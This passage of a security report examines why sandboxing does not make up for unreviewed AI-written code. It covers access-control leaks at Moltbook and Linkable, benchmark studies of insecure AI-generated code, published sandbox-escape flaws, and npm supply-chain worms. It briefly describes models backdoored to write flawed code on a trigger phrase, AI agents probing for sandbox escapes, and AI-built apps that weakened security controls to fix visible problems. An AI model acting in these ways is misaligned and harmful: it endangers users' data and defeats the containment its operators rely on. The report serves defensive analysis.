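Moltbook's failure was in authorization, the step that decides whether a particular person may have particular data. The researchers sent a request to the database's public address with a valid key, and the database's settings allowed it. Nothing escaped from a sandbox. Running Moltbook's server code in the strongest virtual machine available would not have stopped the request, because browsers contacted the database directly.

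Sending every query through a contained server wouldn't have been enough either. A social network's server has permission to read members' messages, and it could still have given them to anyone who asked.

A reviewer who read only the site's code could easily have missed the fault, because a public key in a web page is normal for Supabase and the problem was a missing database setting. The easiest way to find it was to send one request without logging in, as the researchers did. Wiz traced the exposure to that single setting and concluded that such details still benefit from careful human review.

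### Lovable's missing rules

This kind of mistake was already well known. In March 2025, Matt Palmer found it in Linkable, a site that makes websites from LinkedIn profiles. Linkable was built with Lovable, a service that turns written descriptions into web applications. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) explains how he altered one query to Linkable and received its whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses.

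He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase and changed each database request to fetch everything. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 projects (10.3%). The true number was probably higher, because the script checked only home pages and never logged in. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but the test was simple and others could repeat it.

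GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, classes CVE-2025-48757 as incorrect authorization. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That defence is weak because Lovable's customers may not know that access rules exist.

In April 2025, Lovable added a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. He returned to Linkable in May, and its rules now seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the login information from his request, he could read the data again. He also added a record for himself marked "paid", without paying.

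Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) describe a later case in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They audited AI-built sites that were already online and found that an unnamed healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information because of broken access control. They also report a command injection flaw that let an outsider run programs on the server and take full control of its backend. A sandbox around the server could have kept that intruder away from other systems, but it would not have fixed the missing access checks.

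### How often AI-written code is insecure

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from the websites that were online and had AI tools audit each one four times. Two researchers then checked the flaws that automatic testing had not ruled out, and counted a flaw only if both considered it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, in 91% of the 200 applications. Broken access control was the most common type, affecting 64%. Injection, in which a program treats someone's input as commands or code, affected 54%, and faulty login checks affected 51.5%.

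The audit had no comparison group of human-written sites, so the 91% figure doesn't show that AI is worse than people. The audit is more useful for understanding what caused the flaws. More than half broke a security rule that the user's request had never mentioned, and others came from unfinished work. In one site's login code, the AI had left a note to add password checking later, and the published site let people in without checking their passwords.

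In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading AI models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each vulnerability and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. The models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1%.

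The researchers deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities in large projects, so that figure is not the share of all AI-written code that is secure. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a milder result from an older benchmark, BaxBench, in which attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

The differences between types of flaw matter more for containment. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both working and secure, compared with 23.9% for injection, 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Information exposure had only eight scenarios, but every model did best on memory safety and worst on information exposure. Wu and colleagues explain that a memory check is part of writing a function well, whereas the code doesn't show who should see which data. Adding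 one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but information exposure stayed near the bottom.

Newer models write safer code overall. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Every family improved, but in the newest generation between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but failed a security test. Some flaws also became more common. For example, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek more often wrote text searches that an attacker could use to tie up the computer, so a team that upgrades its model can't assume every risk has gone down.

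### Comparisons with human code

Comparisons with human programmers give mixed results. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had older AI models rewrite them from their descriptions. They checked both versions with static analysis, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it. In Python, it flagged 8.0% of the functions by OpenAI's model and 5.6% of the human ones, although the AI's functions were about half as long. In C, the AI models' code had fewer severe memory flaws than the human code. An older study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that two AI models often wrote passwords and keys directly into their code, while human programmers rarely did.

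Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found much smaller differences in code that developers had kept. They identified AI-generated code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with older code of similar length from the same projects. They suggest that developers use AI carefully in real work. Someone who labels AI-written code may well have read it, so the result is not good evidence about code that nobody reads.

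*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports no detectable weakness in 87.9% of AI-written files on GitHub. That figure and the 91% of flawed applications can both hold, because one application contains many files and the GitHub study relied on CodeQL, an automatic analyser that can miss flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test in which CodeQL found the target flaw in 18% of code samples, while people found it in 74%. An analyser that scans for bad code is also poorly suited to detecting a missing access rule, especially one that belongs in the database's settings.

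### What containment does about each flaw

The table assumes that the sandbox has no flaws. It leaves out mistakes that can do harm before a program runs, such as invented package names.

| Flaw | Example | Effect of containment | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | Visitors can read everyone's messages | Leaves the harm | The site sends private data to strangers |
| Injection | A server runs text from a form as a command | Limits the harm | The attacker can use the program's own data and permissions |
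| Leaked secret | A web page contains a private payment key | Leaves the harm | Anyone can use the key from another computer |
| Memory error | A malicious image takes over a decoder | Limits the harm | The attacker controls the decoder's output and any data it holds |
| Resource exhaustion | A search never finishes | Prevents harm to other programs | The site may still stop working |
| Wrong business logic | A customer can mark an unpaid order as paid | Leaves the harm | The shop sends goods for free |

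A sandbox helps more against some kinds of injection than others, which the table can't fully show. It helps against command injection because it restricts what the attacker's commands can reach. In SQL injection, the attacker inserts instructions into a database query, and the sandbox has to allow the database connection because the program needs it. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's code runs in other visitors' browsers, outside the server's sandbox.

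A platform can sometimes prevent a component from leaking a secret by never giving it the secret. For example, the platform could keep the payment key and add it to each approved request as the request leaves the sandbox. A hijacked component would have no key to reveal, though it could still request payments. The remaining danger depends on what the component's permissions allow in combination, as with the EmDash plugin that could both read drafts and send email.

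A team with a sound sandbox can reasonably spend less review time on memory errors and runaway searches, but it should then spend more on access rules, secrets and business logic. Access control and login failures together made up 43% of the flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed, and containment does not prevent most of the harm they cause. In the benchmark results, models were weaker at access control than at memory safety, so the sandbox helps most where the models already do comparatively well.

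The number of flaws can also depend on what a model has just read. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, with either secure or insecure versions of similar code nearby. Insecure examples reduced the share of secure solutions by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The wording of a request matters too. When Deng and colleagues repeated the work that had introduced 70 known flaws, short requests brought the flaw back in 26% of runs and detailed technical ones in 46%, while asking for code "ready for production" cut the rate to 11%. These effects were accidental, but an attacker could plant insecure examples, or tamper with a model so that it writes flawed code only in response to a certain phrase, which ordinary tests could easily miss.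 A sandbox still helps if the flaw is a memory error or a runaway program, but an attacker who can choose the flaw will probably choose one that the sandbox doesn't stop, such as a missing access check.

### Access rules outside the application

A supporter of lighter review could reply that the AI's code should never have been responsible for protecting Moltbook's data. Row-level security is a form of containment, because the database applies it to requests however badly the AI wrote the application. A platform could turn it on for every new table, and Wiz recommends that AI tools do this by default. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue similarly in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that an AI agent's platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

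This would be an improvement, because if row-level security is on and nobody has written a rule, visitors get no rows. Moltbook's pages would have been empty, and somebody would have noticed before the site went viral.

Safe defaults can work very well when the right answer is much the same in every program. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether models could write code that properly checks a digital signature, such as the one on a login token. In Go, 73% of the working programs were insecure because they didn't restrict the signing method. In Python, only 4% were, because the usual library requires the programmer to name the permitted method before it reads the token.

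Access rules are harder because they depend on what the application is for. Suppose an AI builds an appointment site for a clinic, and the platform requires a rule for the appointments table. The AI writes one that lets any logged-in user read the table, so every patient can read every other patient's notes. The site works, and a scanner that checks only whether a rule exists approves it.

A better rule would compare the patient named in each row with the person who is logged in, and make an exception for that patient's doctor. The platform can't determine who should have access, so someone at the clinic has to decide, for instance, whether receptionists may read the notes.

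A safe default can also lead an AI to make an unsafe repair. If the appointments page is empty because no rule permits access, the quickest fix is to give everyone access. Deng and colleagues attributed 100 of the 1,186 flaws in their study to changes that solved a visible problem by weakening a security control. Palmer's notice *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) warns of rules that exist but don't match the application's business logic. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, a vendor's blog post, reports that incorrect or incomplete rules are still the most common flaw the company's scans find in AI-built projects, even though platforms have improved their defaults.

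Even correct ownership rules may not be enough. At Linkable, a rule that let only logged-in customers change their own records would have stopped Palmer's anonymous request. But a logged-in customer could still have marked their own record as paid, unless another rule protected that field. Supabase also doesn't apply row-level security to server code that uses an administrator's key, so an AI can bypass every rule by choosing the wrong key.

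Enforcing access rules outside the application reduces how much code people need to read. The clinic's rules might fill a page or two, while the median application in the collection of AI-built software had 8,254 lines. A reviewer could compare the rules with a list of who should see what, then log in as one patient and try to open another's notes. If the rules are correct and every request has to obey them, mistakes in the appointment page can't give one patient direct access to another's records. The page could still leak a patient's own notes or book the wrong day, so the clinic would need to test for those errors.

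## Published escape flaws in the sandboxes that run AI-written code

Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped Moltbook from leaking its data. Real sandboxes also have flaws, which contained code can sometimes use to take over the host machine. Many products that run AI-written code rely on a few open-source programs, known as engines, to enforce the sandbox boundary. Researchers publish the flaws they find in these engines as CVEs, so a team that hopes to review less code because it has a sandbox can check what flaws have been found in similar ones.

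### What stands between the code and the host

A sandbox runs on a machine called the host. Anyone who controls the host's kernel controls every sandbox on that machine. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how they keep contained code away from the kernel.

Code in a container sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel, which restricts the files, networks and other processes the code can see. A small program sets up those restrictions when the container starts. Docker and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running containers, use a program called runc for this by default, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an overview from CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes. An attacker can escape through a flaw in the kernel or in how runc sets up the container.

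gVisor, a Google project, puts a substitute kernel in between. Engineers call this design a userspace kernel, because the substitute runs as an ordinary program. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that the substitute, named the Sentry, has its own memory management, file system and network software. It handles most system calls without involving the host. An attacker who takes over the Sentry is still inside a process with few permissions and needs another flaw to get out.

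A microVM is a small virtual machine that gives the contained code its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware. A program called a virtual machine monitor supplies the simulated disks and network cards, and KVM, a part of the host's kernel, runs the virtual processor. To reach the host, an attacker needs a flaw in the monitor or in KVM. Firecracker (from Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are microVM engines.

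### Five products on one server

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run AI-written code. Daytona uses runc, and gVisor is both an engine and a product. The other three use microVMs: e2b runs on Firecracker, arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox on libkrun.

The researchers installed all five engines on one Linux server with default settings. They tested how much of the kernel was accessible to contained code, what information about the host that code could obtain, and which extra Linux protections an operator could add. They then used public records to find each engine's published flaws, how long fixes took to reach users, and how much fuzzing the developers do.

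They consider an organisation that runs untrusted code on its own servers. They left out customers attacking each other on shared machines, leaks through the processor's design, and attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes. They ran no exploits, so their conclusions about escapes rest on each product's design and history.

One test covered 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on. Contained code could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and in Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and in a microVM many of these requests go to the contained kernel instead of the host's. Still, the three microVM products differ enough that a buyer can infer little from the label "microVM".

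Another test checked whether the sandboxes leaked any of 28 kinds of information about the host. Microsandbox and e2b leaked none, arrakis one, gVisor two and Daytona ten, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. These leaks do little harm by themselves, but knowing the kernel version and the processor's update level can help an attacker choose an exploit.

### Eleven flaws in two years

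Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 CVEs in the five engines between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. They call a flaw escape-class if it could let someone cross from the sandbox to the host, even if nobody has published a complete attack.

| Engine | Type | Product tested | CVEs | Escape-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | Daytona | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | gVisor | 3 | 0 |
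| Firecracker | MicroVM | e2b | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | arrakis | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | microsandbox | 0 | Unmeasured |

The runc figure fits a longer pattern, since 13 of runc's 16 flaws to date were escapes. Two of gVisor's three flaws leaked information about the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes the third as a file-permission mistake that let users open restricted files. Its severity score is high, at 7.8 out of 10, but the researchers class it as a gain in privileges inside the sandbox rather than an escape. gVisor's only published escape dates from 2018.

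The researchers go too far in calling the two flaws Firecracker's first published escapes, because their own history of the engine includes a possible escape from before 2021.

libkrun has no published flaws, and the researchers refused to rank it for that reason. It also has no public fuzzing, and they found no academic study of its security. It might be very well written, or nobody might have looked hard. A buyer who picks microsandbox for its clean record would be treating a lack of evidence as good news.

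### What an attacker needed

The vendors' advisories make most of the seven escape-class flaws look harder to use than the table suggests.

Three of runc's four flaws were published together in November 2025. Sarai (2025) explains in the maintainers' advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, that all three could lead to a full escape, but only if the attacker influenced how the container was set up, in particular which files and folders it attached. A team that ran AI-written Python in a container image it prepared itself would not have been exposed, but a team that let an AI agent write the Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image) could have been, because a Dockerfile can contain these settings.

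All three flaws involved making runc use the wrong file while it prepared the container, and the maintainers had publicly discussed attacks of this kind as something still to fix. One flaw could disable AppArmor and SELinux, Linux security systems that would otherwise have blocked one or the other of the remaining two flaws. Sarai reports similar mistakes in two other container programs, youki and crun.

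The Firecracker flaw CVE-2026-1386 is in the "jailer", a companion program that confines the virtual machine monitor in case someone breaks out of the microVM. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-1386 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) describes the attacker as a local user of the host who can already write to the jailer's folders. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) adds that AWS services restrict access to those folders, which prevents the attack. Counting the flaw as an escape is defensible because it affects files on the host, but code inside the microVM would need another way out before it could use the flaw.

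Firecracker's other flaw, CVE-2026-5747, is a memory error that contained code could trigger if it had administrator rights inside the microVM. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), it affects a method of connecting simulated devices that is off by default. With that method enabled, the contained code could crash the monitor, but running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom kernel in the microVM.

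Cloud Hypervisor's CVE-2026-45782 comes closest to the usual idea of an escape. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026) explains that contained code could send disk requests that made the monitor free memory that the host's kernel was still using. The flaw affected installations with asynchronous disk access, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov say is the default. The developers warned that it could lead to a full escape. Cloud Hypervisor already had a fuzzing test for the faulty component, but the project's automatic checks compiled the test without running it. A person found the flaw by auditing the code.

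### Flaws in the kernel underneath

The 11 CVEs exclude those in the Linux kernel, which received about 3,500 in the same two years. Most of the kernel CVEs are unrelated to sandboxes, but containers are exposed to any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. The researchers expect gVisor to be exposed to few of these flaws, because so few system calls reach the host. They expect microVMs to face most of them only inside the contained guest kernel.

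In April 2026, researchers disclosed "Copy Fail", a flaw that let an ordinary process alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in its hosted container sandboxes could reach the flaw and, on machines shared by several customers, could affect the file contents other customers saw. Daytona saw no escape to the host in its tests and found no sign of an attack. It protected all its machines within 12 hours, replaced their credentials and stopped new sign-ups until it had finished.

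A customer could therefore have harmed another customer without escaping to the host. The five-product comparison leaves out this kind of attack, although many teams rent sandboxes from a service that puts several customers on the same machine. In May, AWS (2026) was still tracking new kernel flaws related to this one.

MicroVMs also had a kernel problem in July. "Januscape", a flaw in KVM, lets a virtual machine gain full control of its host, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) says the flaw dates back 16 years and reports no known attacks. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* (2026) says it affects nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another) on Intel and AMD processors. A published demonstration crashed the host, and some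 reports mentioned a working escape.

Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun all depend on KVM, but none of their totals include Januscape. arrakis may be the most exposed of the five products. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had found in May that code in an arrakis sandbox could use KVM, and that the default setup allowed nested virtualization. Neither they nor Ubuntu connect this finding to Januscape, but arrakis on an unpatched host looks like the kind of system Januscape threatens. The fix has to go into the host's kernel, so updating arrakis would not be enough.

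A new runc flaw in June was much less serious. In *CVE-2026-41579*, Sarai (2026) explains that a malicious container image could create a few fixed links on the host or delete a file with one particular name. The flaw scored 3.3 out of 10 for severity and did not affect Docker users. Counting flaws without considering severity would give it the same weight as Januscape.

### Privileged containers and late fixes

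A product's settings can weaken a sound container engine. The self-hosted version of Daytona started every container in privileged mode, which gives a container most of an administrator's powers over the host and switches off several of Docker's usual protections. The setting was hard-coded, so an operator could not turn it off in a configuration file.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether operators could add seven standard Linux protections to each product. Five could not be added to Daytona without changing its source code, four of them because of privileged mode. One of the five was user namespaces, which treat an administrator inside a container as an ordinary user outside it. The runc maintainers recommended this protection against two of the three November flaws. The finding may not apply to Daytona's hosted service, which runs its containers with a different program, Sysbox.

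The researchers didn't try to escape the container, but privileged mode removes much of the protection people expect when they rely on a container to make up for not reading the code.

Daytona handled updates better than arrakis. Its standard installation fetched a recent version of runc that already had fixes for all four flaws, whereas arrakis stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days while Cloud Hypervisor's developers released 12 newer ones.

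The 471 days are the engine's age, not the time attackers had to use a published flaw. When the researchers checked, fixes for the two Cloud Hypervisor flaws had been available for about 90 days and 7 days. Those delays are bad enough, particularly as both were still growing because arrakis had no automatic process for updating the engine.

For e2b's self-hosted version, the researchers report 399 days without an engine update. That figure is hard to believe because they give the version as Firecracker 1.14.1, which AWS released in January 2026 to fix the jailer flaw. A more important delay, in adopting the fix for CVE-2026-5747, is better supported. AWS fixed that flaw in April, and e2b's default version still lacked the fix 44 days later, which exposed anyone who had switched on the optional device connection. Customers of e2b's hosted service can't see which version they are using.

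Ubuntu left the three November flaws unfixed in the runc package for its 24.04 release because it considered the changes too intrusive. Anyone who installed that package instead of following Daytona's instructions would have stayed vulnerable however often they updated.

These delays came mostly from the companies that build products on the engines. The engines' developers rarely caused them, and nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers released their fixes between 165 and 458 days before the CVE, so anyone who kept gVisor up to date had each fix before the flaw became public.

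*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a system should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, a team using arrakis can't claim the protection of a modern microVM, because it is running an engine from early 2025.

### When the sandbox allows too much

Craft CMS, a program for managing websites, runs its email templates in a sandbox that lets them call only functions on an approved list. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55792* (2026), one approved function could read files from the server, including the file that usually holds the database password, the keys to outside services and Craft's own security key. A user with permission to edit system emails could have those secrets sent out in a message, then use the security key to take over an administrator's account.

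The function was on the list, so using it was not an escape. Running the whole website in a microVM would not have protected the secrets either, because Craft needs them to run. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55792* (2026) scores the flaw at 6.5 out of 10, below each of the November runc flaws, though exploiting it took no unusual setup beyond the editing permission. Craft's developers fixed it in versions 4.18.0 and 5.10.0.

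Craft already checked which files the function could read, and the secrets file passed every check. Someone had to review what each approved function could do with the files on a real server. This review takes much less work than reading every template, but it is necessary for a sandbox with an approved list.

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running untrusted programs, had similar gaps in its network rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that the product's list of permitted sites did not apply to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, so contained code could still send lookups for any name. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes another restriction that Docker applied when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart, so an operator who tested it before a restart would not have found the flaw.

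### Why the count isn't a probability

The table's numbers aren't enough to rank the sandboxes by how likely they are to fail, or to conclude that runc is four times as likely to fail as Cloud Hypervisor.

The number of known flaws rises when people search harder. Chrome's count of fixed security bugs rose sharply once Google began using AI on the code, but the browser had not become worse. gVisor's developers run continuous public fuzzing, and the flaws they catch and quietly fix may never get a CVE. libkrun has no such program, so its count of zero comes from a much weaker search.

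The flaws are also not independent. Three of runc's four were variants of one problem, published on the same day. Counting them separately makes runc look worse than a single larger flaw would have, though fixing them took about the same amount of work.

How quickly a team installs fixes can matter more than which engine it chose. Suppose one team's engine has four published escapes in two years, and the team installs each fix after one day. Another team's engine has only one escape in that time, but the team takes 90 days to install the fix. An attacker who relies on published flaws could attack the first team on 4 of the 730 days and the second on 90, more than 22 times as many.

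Attackers also need a reason to exploit a sandbox flaw. They have used sandbox escapes against browsers, where a single flaw can affect a very large number of people. In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in how Chrome's processes exchange messages on Windows, after the security company Kaspersky found attackers using it to get past the sandbox and spy on organisations in Russia. That July, Google fixed CVE-2025-6558, a possible sandbox escape in Chrome's graphics code, and said an exploit was already in use.

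Google paid $250,000 for Januscape. An attacker with an unpublished flaw of that value would probably not use it against a small company's invoicing plugin. But once a flaw is public and someone has posted a demonstration, the price falls to almost nothing, and an unpatched small company becomes a reasonable target.

Honest mistakes in AI-written code are very unlikely to cause an escape from any of these engines. Daytona makes this point about Copy Fail, which required deliberate use. A routine that miscalculates sales tax, for example, won't accidentally trigger a use-after-free in a virtual machine monitor. The published escapes matter when an attacker controls the contained code, either by writing it or by taking it over through a bug.

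Review still matters for the second route, where an attacker tries to take over a host through an honestly written component. The attacker first needs a flaw in the component that lets them run their own code, and then a flaw in the sandbox. Reading the component's code, or writing it in a safer language, can remove the first flaw. A team that skips these steps because it has a sandbox is relying on the sandbox alone, and should at least know which version is running.

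### Attackers with AI

AI systems now help people find flaws in sandboxes. Google's agent found the 13-year-old hole in Chromium's boundary, and Mozilla's work with AI models uncovered the gap in RLBox's checks. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting CVE-2026-5747 but doesn't say whether a model found it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also cite KernelGPT, a research system that used the much older GPT-4 to write descriptions of kernel functions for a fuzzer. This helped uncover 24 previously unknown kernel bugs, 11 of which received CVEs.

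Finding flaws tends to make sandboxes safer in the end, if developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. A model that can turn a known flaw into a working attack tends to reduce that safety.

If models improve faster at exploiting flaws than at finding them, the flaws that are already public become more dangerous first. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and a capable model can help turn that information into an attack faster. A 90-day delay that was merely careless when only a few experts could write such an exploit becomes a serious exposure. In the five-product comparison, the researchers called the Cloud Hypervisor flaw and one of Firecracker's "potential" because nobody had published a complete attack. These flaws also become more dangerous, since a model that is good at writing exploits can supply the missing part.

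The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the average number of steps completed on a fixed budget rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in about 18 months. The best single run, by Claude Opus 4.6 on a larger budget, reached 22, and models have improved since. Results improved steadily with more computing time, so an attacker can get further by paying for more of it.

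The contained program may be an AI agent, which can look for a way out while it runs. A reviewer could in principle read all of an ordinary program's code beforehand, but an agent writes new code in response to what it finds, so nobody can review that code in advance. SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can escape from containers in which the researchers have planted a known flaw. It covers only Docker-style containers, and as of May there was no equivalent test for gVisor or the microVM engines.

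## The Shai-Hulud worm and harm done before deployment

An attacker doesn't need a flaw like Januscape if the malicious code has already run on a machine with no sandbox. Most software passes through several such machines before anyone uses it.

Suppose a team asks an AI agent to write an invoicing plugin. The agent writes the code on a developer's laptop and adds dependencies, packages of other people's code that the plugin needs. A package manager downloads them from a registry, a public store of packages. A package can include an install script, which many package managers have traditionally run automatically. The team tests the plugin, and a build server then installs everything again, repeats the tests and publishes the result. A production server starts the plugin in its sandbox only after all these steps.

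| Stage | What runs | Credentials typically within reach | Does the production sandbox apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | The AI agent and the code editor | The developer's logins for code hosting, cloud services and AI tools | No |
| Package installation | Install scripts from dependencies | Everything on the machine that installs them | No |
| Tests | The plugin and its dependencies | The same, plus passwords for test databases | No |
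| Build server | Installation and tests again | Tokens for changing code, publishing packages and deploying to the cloud | No |
| Registry | Nothing from the plugin | Publishers' tokens control what it distributes | No |
| Production | The finished plugin | Whatever the team grants | Yes |

In production, the plugin can read customer records and send mail. On the build server, its dependencies can often reach a token for publishing software in the company's name, so they may have more power before the sandbox starts than inside it.

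### Two attacks in 2025

Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that copies itself from victim to victim. It spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which the code-hosting company GitHub runs. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the first warning to 14 September 2025. Attackers had taken over maintainers' accounts and added malicious install scripts to popular packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages.

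CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how the worm spread. It searched each machine for credentials, especially GitHub tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, then sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose machine it was on, added itself to that developer's packages and published them. Installing one infected package was enough to spread the worm further, even if nobody ran the program that needed the package.

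A second version appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages across 1,092 versions, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The worm could use one developer's npm token to infect up to 100 packages. If it could neither steal data nor spread, it tried to delete the user's home folder.

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* draws on more than 30,000 repositories of stolen data. In 99% of infections, the malware ran from a script that npm starts before installing the package. The repositories held up to 400,000 different secrets, but only about 2.5% of them passed an automatic check, and more than half of those were login tokens that soon expired. The rest still included hundreds of working credentials. In an early count, Wiz had verified 775 GitHub tokens and 788 keys to the three big cloud services. The part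 of the worm meant to empty companies' cloud password stores never seems to have worked, probably because of a bug.

Trigger.dev, a software company, published an account of its infection. One of its engineers installed a compromised package on a development machine about 16 hours after the first malicious packages went live. The attacker stole the engineer's credentials and got into the company's GitHub organisation. The worm never infected the packages that Trigger.dev publishes. A sandbox around the company's production software would have made no difference, because the attack began on a development machine.

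Withdrawing a package from a registry doesn't remove the copies people already have. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* attributes over 90% of the lingering infections to one malicious extension for code editors. Its registry withdrew the malicious version on 26 November and went back to the previous one, but editors that already had the malicious version kept it because there was no newer version to install.

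### ChainDrop

By October 2026, Trent (2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. The most important one of the year was ChainDrop, on 4 August. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, found that it infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours and that it descended from the November worm. ChainDrop started with keyv, a data-storage library with over 150 million downloads a week.

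The attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and released the malware through the project's own publishing process. The attacker left the library's working code unchanged but added two files to the package and an instruction to run one of them during installation, so someone who read every function in the library would have found nothing wrong. For about 20 minutes, the project contained a test that treated the malicious step as intended behaviour.

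Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that ChainDrop also collected credentials for AI coding tools. On build servers, it searched the memory of running jobs, where it could find tokens meant to disappear when the job finished. Unit 42 identified 453 public repositories of stolen data. This total isn't comparable to November's much higher one, because ChainDrop encrypted most of its data and sent it to a private server.

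The worm could also spread without an installation. According to Microsoft, it used stolen GitHub credentials to add settings to its victims' projects for the AI coding tool Claude Code and the editor VS Code. These settings were meant to run the malware when another developer opened the project or started an AI session in it. Unit 42 found that only the VS Code route worked in the sample it studied.

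### Packages that models invent

Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop infected real packages, so a team could be infected by either worm even if its AI-written code named the right library. AI models add another risk because they sometimes name packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt a model for code, note the made-up package names in its output and register malware under them.

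In the first large measurement, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, and the open model was no longer an outlier. Out of 1,000 responses, 22 to 34 would contain at least one invented name. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could affect users of several companies' models.

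A package name invented by a model is harmless until somebody registers it, because the installation fails. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them, or about 1%. At least one contained malware, but he did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. On this evidence, the danger is real but much smaller than that from worms in popular packages.

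How often models invent package names depends heavily on the request. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found invented names in responses to 0 to 10% of routine requests, but 40 to 73% of requests designed to provoke them. They propose checking whether each package exists before installing it. This check catches names nobody has registered but misses names an attacker has registered, so they add a classifier that looks for suspicious details in the package's name and registry entry.

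Churilov did not test AI agents that can look up packages, and looking them up might eliminate most invented names. But if an agent also installs packages by itself, the developer loses a chance to notice an unfamiliar one before installation.

### Scripts, versions and credentials

Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that almost every npm worm and credential stealer since late 2025 ran during installation, before any application code loaded. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* that npm would no longer run dependencies' install scripts unless a developer allowed them. According to Robert, a technical blogger, the package manager pnpm had made this change in January 2025.

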